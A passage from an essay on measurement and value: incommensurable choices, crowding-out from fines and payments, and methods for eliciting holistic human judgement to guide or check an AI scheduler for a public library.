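Nguyen's own history suggests that the freedom to stop isn't always enough. In an excerpt from the book, *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, he recalls that although nobody made him chase difficulty grades, he wanted the next one so badly that his climbing became clumsy, until a friend told him to savour the movement. In the same excerpt, he describes how rankings of journals and philosophy departments took over his early career, even though they were only two websites with no official authority. But he says he would never have discovered the pleasure of moving well on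 rock if the grades hadn't pushed him to attempt harder climbs.

A temporary score may be a reasonable compromise. Suppose the library's branches competed for a month to lend the most books, and staff then discussed whether the contest had been good for the library. The loan count would work rather like a game, unlike a permanent target that appears in every annual review.

### When two options have no ranking

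Even if the council has escaped value capture and its members know what they care about, they may be unable to rank their options. The usual word for this is incommensurability, which philosophers use in several senses. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves it for values that lack a common unit, and points out that a missing unit doesn't rule out a ranking. People can be sure that one thing is better than another without being able to say how much better. In the more troubling cases, neither option is better and they aren't equal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word for these cases, as I do from here on.

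The main argument that such cases exist is the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, but it works equally well for a library. Suppose a grant will pay for either a local history archive or weekly visits to housebound readers. After a long discussion, the council thinks neither is better. That might mean that the two are exactly as good as each other. To find out, imagine that a donor offers to add £50 worth of better shelving to the archive:

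1. The archive is neither better nor worse than the visits.
2. The archive with the shelving is better than the archive without it.
3. The archive with the shelving is not better than the visits.
4. Therefore the archive and the visits are not equally good.

Most people feel that £50 of extra shelving for the archive wouldn't settle the choice between the archive and the visits. If the two had been equally good, it would have, because any improvement to the archive would have made it better than the visits.

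No system that gives each option a single number can reproduce these judgements. If the archive scores higher or lower than the visits, the system contradicts the first judgement. If they score the same, the shelving puts the archive ahead, which contradicts the third.

Several philosophers reject the argument's conclusion. Some think that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that the council doesn't know which. If so, a machine with more information might rank them correctly. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that the archive is better. On that view, a machine that ranks the options in such a case is deciding where to draw the line rather than discovering which is better, though somebody may have to make that decision.

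Raz accepts the conclusion and isn't troubled by its consequences. If neither option is worse than the other, there is good reason to choose either, and a scheduler that picks the archive makes no mistake. The only mistake would be to report that the archive was the better choice. But I think the scale of AI decisions matters. If a hundred councils faced this choice, some would probably choose the archive and others the visits. If they all used the same scheduler with the same weights, they would all get archives and no housebound reader would get a visit.

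The small-improvement argument shows that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but Chang thinks the two could still be related in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that one small step up the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

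Arguments from small steps are risky, because a similar one seems to show that nobody ever goes bald. If this one works, though, it affects which choices AI should make. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that a machine may toss a coin between options that are incomparable, or whose ranking is uncertain or vague, but that being on a par does not make a coin toss permissible. People resolve choices between options on a par by committing to one. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a report of a talk Chang gave in 2025, describes her view that if Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par, committing to Harry makes him the best person for you to spend your life with. A machine could predict that commitment but could not make it for you. Chang therefore wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and pass them to people. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell,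 calls forcing a ranking on such options "itself a kind of value distortion".

That seems right for marriage but doubtful for smaller choices. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) thinks it entirely appropriate to choose arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, though they may also be incommensurable. Chang allows tossing a coin for other reasons, such as saving time. A scheduler that compares thousands of rotas every night would overwhelm the council if it referred every hard choice to them.

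### What a system that ranks can do

Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify these choices because designers build them as optimisers. Most of these systems combine their objectives into one weighted score, which assumes that every pair of options can be ranked. Others use Pareto optimisation, which keeps every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. This would keep both the archive and the visits, but it would also keep some absurd options. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, because each is better than the other in at least one respect. The method doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones, or incommensurable options from equal ones. Wang grants that this argument doesn't apply directly to large language models, which can discuss a choice and describe it as hard. But that description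 doesn't affect the decision if a scheduler then acts on whichever option scored highest.

A simple partial remedy is to score options with a range of weights. Suppose the archive earns 8 points for learning and 2 for company, while the visits earn 3 and 6. If learning has weight *w* and company 1 − *w*, then

archive = 2 + 6*w*, and visits = 6 − 3*w*.

The archive wins when *w* is above about 0.44. If the council considers any weight between 0.3 and 0.6 reasonable, the system should report that neither option wins. Better shelving might raise the archive's learning score to 8.1, but that lowers the crossing point only to about 0.4396, so there is still no winner. A system with *w* fixed at exactly 4/9 would instead have reported a tie without the better shelving and a win for the archive with it. The council has to choose the range, and people may disagree about that too, but the method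 doesn't require anyone to decide whether Raz, Broome or Chang is right.

The council's choice will still imply a price, but Raz and Chang need only deny that this price existed beforehand. Wang's example of donated livers shows that a ranking is compatible with this view. When a liver becomes available, doctors need a single ranked list of patients, and one possible rule orders them by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Dimitris Bertsimas and his colleagues simulated hundreds of such rules and recorded how each affected total deaths, regional fairness and transport distance. They discarded any rule that was worse than another on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The allocation system still produces one ranking for each liver, but only after people have argued about the trade-off.

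A fixed score also has one advantage over case-by-case choice. Someone who treats two careers as incommensurable might give up music for law, then law for a slightly worse career in music, and end up worse off though each choice seemed reasonable. A system with one consistent score can't do this, since it never swaps an option for one that scores lower. Broome thinks people can avoid this by sticking to an earlier choice unless they are prepared to disown it. For a scheduler, a rule against reversing a decision without new information would probably be enough.

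### When a price changes the activity

Some goods may depend on people's refusal to put a price on them. Raz imagines someone offering you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would feel insulted, and he takes this as a sign that you can only be capable of companionship if you believe it can't be exchanged for money. Someone who would take the offer has chosen a life without this kind of companionship, which Raz doesn't consider irrational. Nor does he claim that companionship is worth more than money. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions someone has joined. That may be true, but the conventions are real, and if a city paid volunteers for each visit to a housebound reader, the readers might stop thinking of the volunteers as friends.

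The best-known field evidence comes from a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when they were late a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) for each child whose parents were ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

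The fine increased the number of late arrivals, which roughly doubled at the six centres over the next few weeks, while there was no such change at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but late arrivals stayed at the higher level until the study ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made her extra time something they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. Only the first involves a change in what parents valued. Both are consistent with the effect persisting, because parents who had learned that the centres were lenient wouldn't forget it. The fine was under 1% of the monthly fee, and a large one might well have worked. The doubling is a rough estimate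 because the treated group had only six centres.

Studies in other settings have had mixed results. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked people in Sweden whether they would take a health examination to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed when offered nothing and only 30% when offered about $7. Payment made no significant difference among men. But in 2013 Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of real blood donations and found that 18 of 19 incentives had increased them. Small charges can also work as intended. After Ireland introduced a 15-cent levy on plastic bags in 2002, shoppers cut their use by around 90%. So prices sometimes crowd out other motives, but we can't assume that they will.

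Fines and payments do more than measure, so none of this shows that counting alone does harm. Jordan Etkin tested whether it does in six experiments published in 2016. People who had a measure of what they were doing, such as steps walked or pages read, did more of it but enjoyed it less, and some were less likely to carry on afterwards. Etkin suggests that the count drew their attention to output and made a pastime feel like work. This supports Nguyen's worry about play, although the experiments were short and the activities mostly minor.

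### Putting unlike things on one scale

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens examine a broader kind of change in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998). Commensuration means expressing different qualities in a common measure, as cost-benefit analysis does with money. It turns differences in kind into differences in amount, so people who once argued about what a river was for end up arguing about how much it is worth. It also makes some concerns easy to discuss and others almost impossible to raise.

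Espeland studied the proposed Orme Dam in Arizona, which was never built. It would have flooded the reservation of the Fort McDowell Yavapai. The government offered to buy the land, but the community refused. Many Yavapai objected to putting any price on the land, because they considered it part of who they were. Officials could still treat the refusal as a sign that the offer was too low. An analyst who entered any number for the land, however large, would have missed the objection.

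Refusing to use numbers could let the powerful do as they please. Porter's history supports this worry as well as Nguyen's. He found that officials tend to adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers formalised its cost-benefit analysis under pressure from railways, power companies and rival agencies that wanted to challenge its projects. Published rules leave officials less room to reward friends. Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), a report of a talk, accepts that metrics are often essential for detecting discrimination and preventing corruption.

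Weaker groups also produce their own numbers, a practice Isabelle Bruno, Emmanuel Didier and Tommaso Vitale called "statactivism" in 2014. One example is the BIP 40, an index of inequality and poverty that French activists launched in 2002 and named in parody of the CAC 40 stock index. A council would find it harder to ignore a count showing that 400 housebound residents had gone a year without a visitor than to ignore one lonely pensioner.

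Nguyen doesn't dispute the benefits, but in an interview, Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), he says that transparency and trust trade off against each other. People without expertise must be able to understand a public metric, so it will often miss what an expert sees, and experts who are evaluated by it may stop using their judgement. How much of this loss is worth accepting depends on how far people can trust the experts. Where officials have a record of favouritism, a crude number that everyone can check may well be better than relying on their discretion.

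### Which activities the argument covers

The case against measurement is strongest for friendship and play, and it extends to hobbies and much of family life, where the value depends on the particular people involved. A city that used an AI system to allocate "friendship points" would probably damage the friendships it was trying to support, even if the points were accurate.

The argument is much weaker for harms that people suffer in similar ways. A stroke is bad for almost anyone, and so is a long wait in pain. Measuring waiting times doesn't undermine anyone's relationship with a hospital, and the patients who benefited from England's four-hour target didn't need to care about the figure. Managers could still be subject to value capture, but a shared standard fits the patients' needs fairly well.

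Chang goes further, arguing in Cheng's report that any proxy that isn't itself a value judgement must fail to match what people value across a wide range of circumstances. Her example is a hiring algorithm that favours CVs like those of current staff, and so marks down good applicants from other backgrounds. She wants specialised AI systems that work with "evaluative facts" instead. It isn't clear how a machine would obtain such facts except from people's recorded judgements, which can be mistaken too. Her claim is also compatible with using a proxy for a narrow purpose, such as a count of submitted housing forms that the library uses only to decide which evenings need a second member of staff.

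Most public services combine both kinds of activity. When a librarian helps a widower with his housing form, it matters a great deal to him whether he keeps his flat, and the library could record that outcome without much risk. The half-hour of conversation may matter to him too, partly because she didn't seem to be in a hurry. If the library also timed the conversations and set a target for them, she would have a reason to keep talking that had nothing to do with him, and he might notice.

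## The case for holistic human judgement, and how to elicit it

A librarian who helps a widower with his housing form can probably tell afterwards whether the conversation went well, but she would struggle to write a scoring sheet for it. Some researchers who study assessment think a lot of complicated work, such as writing legal briefs, is like this. In their view, anyone who wants to use experienced people's knowledge, including the designer of an AI system, should ask for their overall verdict rather than the criteria behind it.

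### Why ask for the verdict

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) argues for holistic grading of open-ended university work such as essays and designs. In analytic grading, the teacher scores the work on each of a preset list of criteria and combines the scores by a formula. In holistic grading, the teacher judges the work as a whole and then gives reasons. The two grades can differ, because an essay that strikes the teacher as brilliant may not excel on every criterion, and a mediocre one may do well on all of them. Some teachers then quietly change the scores until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves.

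Sadler offers several explanations for the mismatch. Published lists of criteria for written work commonly contain six to 12 items, but he once gathered more than 50 from such lists and could have kept going. An essay's main strength may not be on the list, and a teacher who follows the rules then has to ignore it. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words. Adding up scores also lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another, so a beautifully presented essay that doesn't answer the question still earns marks for presentation.

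Criteria can also interact. A librarian should be quick when the visitor has a bus to catch but not when the visitor is upset, so no fixed weight for speed will be right. With six criteria, 15 pairs might interact, as might more than 40 larger combinations.

Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it doesn't show how often the two grades disagree. He also proposes a demanding test for any list of criteria. No one should be able to find outstanding work that falls short on some of them, or poor work that is strong on all of them.

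He also admits that traditional holistic marking has serious faults. A run of excellent essays makes the next one look worse. Teachers give higher marks to students they like, show racial or gender bias, and become more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile. There is also no independent measure of an essay's quality that could show whose verdict was right. Researchers have developed several ways of asking for overall verdicts that reduce some of these problems.

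### Comparative judgement

Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, complained that examination boards break a student's work into many tiny marks so that markers will agree, then trust that the total reflects the work's quality. He wanted examiners to judge the whole script instead. But according to the psychologist Donald Laming, all judgements are comparisons, so a marker who gives an essay a B is comparing it with other essays she remembers, and her colleagues remember different ones. Pollitt therefore proposed showing each judge two scripts and asking which is better.

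Comparative judgement goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. *Comparative Judgement* (2023), from the English examination board AQA, explains it with height. Most people can't guess a stranger's height exactly, but they can nearly always tell which of two people is taller. Comparing also removes the effect of differences in strictness, because a harsh judge and a generous one may give the same two essays very different marks while agreeing on which is better.

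The judge's task is simple. In *Sleep supports the consolidation of newly learned statistical concepts*, ten markers with PhDs in psychology saw pairs of written answers side by side and pressed the left or right key to choose the one that better explained a statistical idea to a beginner. Each marker judged 118 pairs.

A statistical model then turns the choices into a scale. The usual one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each item a strength *s*, and

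P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).

The odds that A beats B are therefore *s*_A to *s*_B. Suppose the judges are comparing library rotas. If A beats B 75% of the time, A is three times as strong as B. If B beats C 60% of the time, B is 1.5 times as strong as C. A is then 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as strong as C, and the model predicts that A will beat C in 4.5/5.5 of comparisons, or about 82%, even if nobody has compared them. This means judges don't have to compare every pair. The sleep researchers had 118 answers, which could form 6,903 pairs, but they needed only 1,180 judgements.

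The model also helps organisers find unreliable judges. In Pollitt's example, a judge prefers a script that had only an 8.6% chance of winning. Every judge makes a few surprising choices, but an organiser can question a judge who makes many. Organisers can also check for bias, such as a preference for neat handwriting or for scripts from the judge's own examination board. Pollitt notes that organisers can detect this second bias only if some judges have it more strongly than others.

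The model assumes that all options lie on a single scale, which may be false. Suppose residents prefer rota A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 60% to 40%. The best-fitting strengths are equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair, even though residents clearly prefer one rota in each. It also can't distinguish options that are equally good from options that are on a par in Chang's sense, since both may produce a split close to 50–50.

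In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, most of them from education. They found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, or 300 for 30 rotas. To estimate reliability, they repeatedly split the judges at random into two groups, scored the items separately from each group's choices, and correlated the two sets of scores. The median correlation was 0.79, with a range from 0.26 to 0.99. These correlations understate the reliability of the full results, because each group supplies only half the data.

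Some of the lower reliability figures came from studies in which ordinary consumers compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas. These studies collected over 100 comparisons per item, so a shortage of data probably isn't the cause. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that people simply prefer different foods. A council that got a low figure for its rotas should likewise consider whether residents want different things from the library.

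The number of comparisons needed depends partly on which pairs the judges see. If *p* is the chance that one script beats the other, a comparison's information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so a pair in which one script wins 90% of the time provides only 36% as much information as an even match. Pollitt therefore suggested using early results to choose later pairs, much as chess tournaments match winners with winners. However, this adaptive pairing inflates the usual reliability statistic. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, examined 150 school English essays that examiners had judged using both adaptive and random pairing. The statistic was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing, yet the scores from random pairs better predicted the pupils' other English results.

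Benton and Gallacher also doubt that the method works because judges compare essays. They took the ordinary marks that seventeen examiners had given the same essays and turned them into artificial comparisons, counting whichever essay an examiner had marked higher as the winner. The resulting scores predicted pupils' other results about as well as real comparisons did. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from collecting many judgements of each essay and adjusting for strict and lenient judges.

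The method can also take longer than marking. Comparing two essays took 3.5 minutes on average, while marking one took roughly seven. But with random pairing, each essay appeared in about 13 comparisons. Since each comparison covers two essays, that works out at around 23 minutes of judges' time per essay.

### The consensual assessment technique

The psychologist Teresa Amabile faced a similar problem in 1982, when she wanted to measure creativity but could find no objective criteria for it. She defined a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. The judges may not know why they find something creative, as Jeffries (2012) points out in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, but their agreement is enough.

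*A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* describes her procedure. Everyone attempts the same open-ended task, such as making a collage. Experienced judges, each working alone, then rate all the results in random order, comparing them with one another rather than with an outside standard. They also rate qualities such as technical skill and visual appeal, so researchers can check whether the judges are using "creative" to mean just "well made". Researchers usually average the judges' ratings.

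Panels can be small. In *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*, three psychology students rated drawings from 0 to 4 for creativity, and their agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But they had first taken 20 hours of training on theories of creativity and looked at examples of creative art, so their agreement may be partly due to this shared preparation.

Non-experts are a poor substitute for experts, at least for judging poetry. When ten experts and 106 non-experts rated the creativity of 205 poems, the non-experts disagreed among themselves and their ratings didn't match the experts'.

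Cseh and Jeffries note in *A scattered CAT* that many researchers regard the technique as a gold standard. Its weakness is that it defines creativity by expert agreement, so by definition the experts can't all be wrong. But in 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon rejected Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, which later critics saw as a founding work of modern art. Similarly, a library that let senior librarians define good service might miss a new kind of help that none of them had learned to value.

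The ratings also depend on the other work in the batch, since an average collage looks better among weak ones. If a panel rated the library's help-desk conversations in January and again in June, nobody could tell from the averages whether the help had improved. For exams, Pollitt suggests mixing some of the previous years' scripts in with the new ones so that judges compare them directly, and the same remedy would work here.

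### The mediating assessments protocol

Some decisions come up only once, so there is no batch to compare. A council might have to decide, for instance, whether to buy an AI scheduler at all. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researchers Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a method for such choices in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Their mediating assessments protocol has three main steps:

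1. Before discussing the proposal, the council agrees on a handful of things it needs to assess, such as the effects on lending, on visitors who need help and on staff.
2. Different people assess each of these from the evidence, as independently as possible, and give it a rating. They might say that the effect on lending would be better than in 70% of similar projects.
3. The council looks at all the ratings together, discusses them, and only then reaches an overall verdict.

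The delay is meant to stop an early impression from influencing how councillors judge everything else. Without it, a councillor charmed by the salesman may read every later fact in the scheduler's favour. But the council doesn't make its final decision by formula, so it can still give weight to something that wasn't on its list. This partly answers Sadler's objection to preset criteria, although people may find it hard to notice what they haven't been asked to assess.

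Much of the support for the protocol comes from research on job interviews. In the 1950s Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for assessing recruits. Interviewers had to rate six traits one at a time, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. That intuitive score predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six ratings, and both did much better than the unstructured interviews they replaced. This result is encouraging for delayed intuition, but a council can't check its judgement of a scheduler as easily as an army can check how its recruits turned out. The protocol also takes several people's time for each decision, so it suits a choice the council makes once a year but not one a computer makes every night.

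### Citizens' panels

Expertise can't settle every question. A librarian may know better than anyone how to comfort a confused visitor, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much of the city's money to spend on it. Citizens' panels put such questions to ordinary people. Organisers select members at random, usually adjusting the selection to reflect the population's age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the issue in small groups, and vote on recommendations.

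The best-known example is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and a chair, and spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Of the members who voted, 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum the following year, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The questions differed and a long campaign separated the two votes, so the similar percentages may be partly a coincidence, but they suggest that the assembly's views had stayed fairly close to the public's.

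Five weekends of 99 people's time is far too much for a small decision like a library rota. Reliability is also hard to assess, because organisers rarely put the same question to two separate panels. A persuasive member or a one-sided expert could sway a panel, and nobody would see what a different panel would have decided.

Online versions cost less. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans how an AI system should behave. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's statements on Polis, a website designed to find statements with support across groups that usually disagree. Anthropic then trained a model on principles based on the results.

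### Interviews and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that this kind of voting produces statements too vague to use. For example, the Anthropic exercise produced the statement that the AI should be fun. Voters may have meant quite different things by that, and it doesn't help a chatbot talk to someone who is grieving.

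They defined a value more specifically, as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, when someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, whether it is open is only a practical matter, but whether it is quiet enough for a real conversation reflects something they care about.

The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl asking what to do about a pregnancy, or one from a parent whose son won't do his homework. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked participants what the reply should take into account. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves or people they admired. It then summarised what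 they cared about on a "values card", which they could edit. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card, and that the whole process typically took 15 minutes.

Participants also read three short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

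To find the best value for a situation, they used PageRank, an algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that also score well. So if some people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, the judgement that A is wiser than B also raises D's score.

One value on abortion, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. Women who had considered or had an abortion expressed it more often than any other value. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. This is a single example, though, and only 22% of the 60 relevant conversations produced that value.

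Participants liked the process. 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was in a fair position after seeing it beside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise. The method also scored higher than Polis on every survey question compared. These results only cover how people felt about the exercise, because the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph and participants couldn't judge its behavior.

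The agreement may also be shallower than it appears. One participant wanted the chatbot to encourage the girl to make her own choice, while another wanted it to help her find older and wiser people to talk to. A chatbot can easily do both, so the two participants may agree on how it should give advice and still disagree as much as ever about whether abortion is wrong. GPT-4 also wrote its stories to make each change of value look like progress, so some of the votes may reflect good storytelling, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge.

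### Three ways into an AI decision

Developers can use people's verdicts as a training signal. Suppose judges compare 300 pairs of old rotas, and the city trains a model to predict the resulting Bradley-Terry scores. The scheduler could then search for rotas with high predicted scores. Help for visitors would begin to count, without anyone having to define good help. Developers train chatbots on human approval in much the same way.

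The predicted score would still be a proxy, and a scheduler that searched far beyond the rotas the judges had seen could exploit its errors. Yang and colleagues also note that comparisons may preserve more of what experts know than a rubric does, but are harder to audit once combined into scores. If the scheduler kept closing the help desk on Tuesdays, the council would have no list of criteria to check for the reason.

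The council could instead keep loans as the scheduler's only objective and use the verdicts as a periodic check. Every three months, judges would compare accounts of recent weeks with accounts of weeks before the scheduler arrived, without knowing which were which. Suppose they preferred the recent weeks in only 14 of 40 comparisons. If the library were just as good as before and the comparisons were independent, a result at least that poor would happen only about 4% of the time, so the council would have good reason to pause the scheduler and investigate. Following Neth's advice to stop in time requires a warning, which this check would provide and the loan count can't.

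The check is limited by what the judges see. If the accounts contained only loan figures and opening hours, a holistic verdict would miss what the loan count misses. The judges would need librarians' notes, letters from visitors or, better still, an afternoon in the library.

Verdicts can also set limits on what a system may trade away. A citizens' panel might decide that help for visitors should never fall below 25 hours a week, and that home visits should never stop without a public vote. Setting limits requires far fewer judgements than training does. But like any block of reserved hours, the minimum implies a value for help relative to other uses of the time. That value changes with the season, so the panel would need to review the minimum from time to time.

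### Who is asked, and who is outvoted

All these methods depend on the choice of judges. The experience with poems favours experts, but experts and the people they serve often know different things. A librarian can tell whether the advice the widower got about his form was correct, but only the widower knows whether he felt hurried. The city could ask both and keep their answers separate to see where they differ. It would also have to look for people who no longer come to the library, since a survey at the help desk would miss them.

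Combining verdicts can also leave a minority's preferences ignored. Suppose 100 residents choose between a rota with longer evening opening hours and one with visits to housebound readers. Eighty prefer the evening rota, and the 20 who are housebound prefer the visits. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evening rota is four times as strong. A scheduler that picks the stronger rota will pick it every week, rather than four weeks in five, and the visits will end. Each choice counts the same, even if most of the 80 barely care and the visits are the only company some of the 20 have.

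The council could calculate scores for each group as well as for everyone, so that it at least knows whom a decision hurts. It could set a limit to protect some visits, or follow Polis and favour proposals that both groups support. Klingefjord and colleagues object that Polis's approach rewards bland proposals and ignores what a few people have learned from experience.

Their own method is to look for a further value that both sides consider wiser than their original ones. In about 4% of cases they found no such value and left the conflict out of the graph, which leaves the decision to the AI system. They accept that some conflicts are really about who wins and who loses, and suggest voting or separate models for different groups. Separate models might work for chatbots, since two people can use different ones. But they wouldn't help when a commuter and a housebound reader both need the same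 librarian on Thursday evening, because there can be only one rota.

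## Whether holistic judgements are more accurate than formulas and rubrics

People's verdicts are worth collecting only if they are good. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the mid-20th century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Yet in a recent experiment, lawyers who compared whole documents did better than lawyers who scored them against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The researchers were measuring different things, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict.

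### Experts against formulas

Suppose the library needs a new librarian for its help desk. The manager has each applicant's written test, interview rating and reference. She can weigh these in her head to form a holistic judgement, or put them on the same scale and add them up. Psychologists call using a fixed rule like this mechanical combination. Both methods use the same information, and a year later the library can check which one better predicted the new librarian's performance.

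In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty comparisons between statistical predictions and those of skilled people, on topics that included academic performance and parole violations. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he found that the statistical methods consistently predicted better, and many clinicians didn't believe him.

Later reviews mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies had favoured the clinician. So formulas are rarely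 less accurate than clinicians, but the two are often about equally accurate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports a small average advantage for formulas, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

The gap is larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, analysed 25 groups of workers and students from 17 studies. In each study, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome, and the formula never used information that the experts lacked. These are the average correlations between prediction and outcome:

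| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance is 57% higher than that of holistic judgement, but the practical gain is smaller than that figure suggests. If predictions and performance are normally distributed, a manager choosing between two random applicants would pick the better one about 65% of the time with the formula and 59% of the time without it. That is still a worthwhile improvement over hundreds of appointments, and it costs almost nothing.

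The experts did worse than the formula even though they often had more information, but there were exceptions. In one group of 38 students, teachers' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, compared with 0.54 for the formula. The formula's advantage also disappeared for two of the five outcomes when Kuncel and colleagues corrected most strictly for the way a formula fits quirks of the data it was built on.

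Modern statistical methods don't always beat human judgement. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* describes therapists who predicted which of their patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63% of the time and a machine-learning model 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model's did not make it more accurate. The therapists' confidence did not predict whether they were right, and there was no sign that they improved with practice.

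*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* warns that many reviews mix fields as different as finance and medicine, which makes it hard to know what they imply for a particular clinic. It also notes that simple rules of thumb sometimes predict better than statistical models. But this gives little support to holistic judgement, because a rule of thumb that someone applies the same way every time is also a formula.

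### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

A formula can beat an expert without using any data on outcomes. Suppose the library manager rates 100 applicants, and a statistician works out how much weight she gives, on average, to the test, the interview and the reference. A formula with those weights will usually predict performance better than she does, even though it is based only on her ratings.

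The formula is more accurate than she is because she is inconsistent. She may give the interview more weight after meeting someone charming, or skim a reference because she is tired. If these departures from her usual weights are unrelated to how good the applicants are, they only add noise, which the formula removes.

Kuncel and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", which uses four correlations:

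- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear formula's predictions.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and a linear model of those verdicts, and so measures her consistency.
- *G* is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and those of the model of the judge.
- *C* is the correlation between what the best formula misses in the outcome and what the model of the judge misses in her verdicts. It is positive if her departures from her usual weights contain some insight.

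The accuracy of each is then

judge = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

model of the judge = *G* · *R*ₑ.

Suppose *R*ₑ is 0.5, *G* is 0.8 and *R*ₛ is 0.7. If her departures from her model contain no insight, *C* is zero, so her accuracy is 0.28 and the model's is 0.40. She would need a *C* of about 0.2 to beat the model. Kuncel and colleagues cite research that found that *C* is typically zero or very small.

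Overruling a formula is sometimes obviously right. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go this week too, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A reference that mentions theft would be a similar case for the library. But experts tend to find too many such exceptions, and on average these don't seem to make their predictions more accurate.

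*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* says that many practitioners don't feel that their decisions are suboptimal. They also have little chance to find out, because a manager who sees how her hires turned out never sees how the people she rejected would have done.

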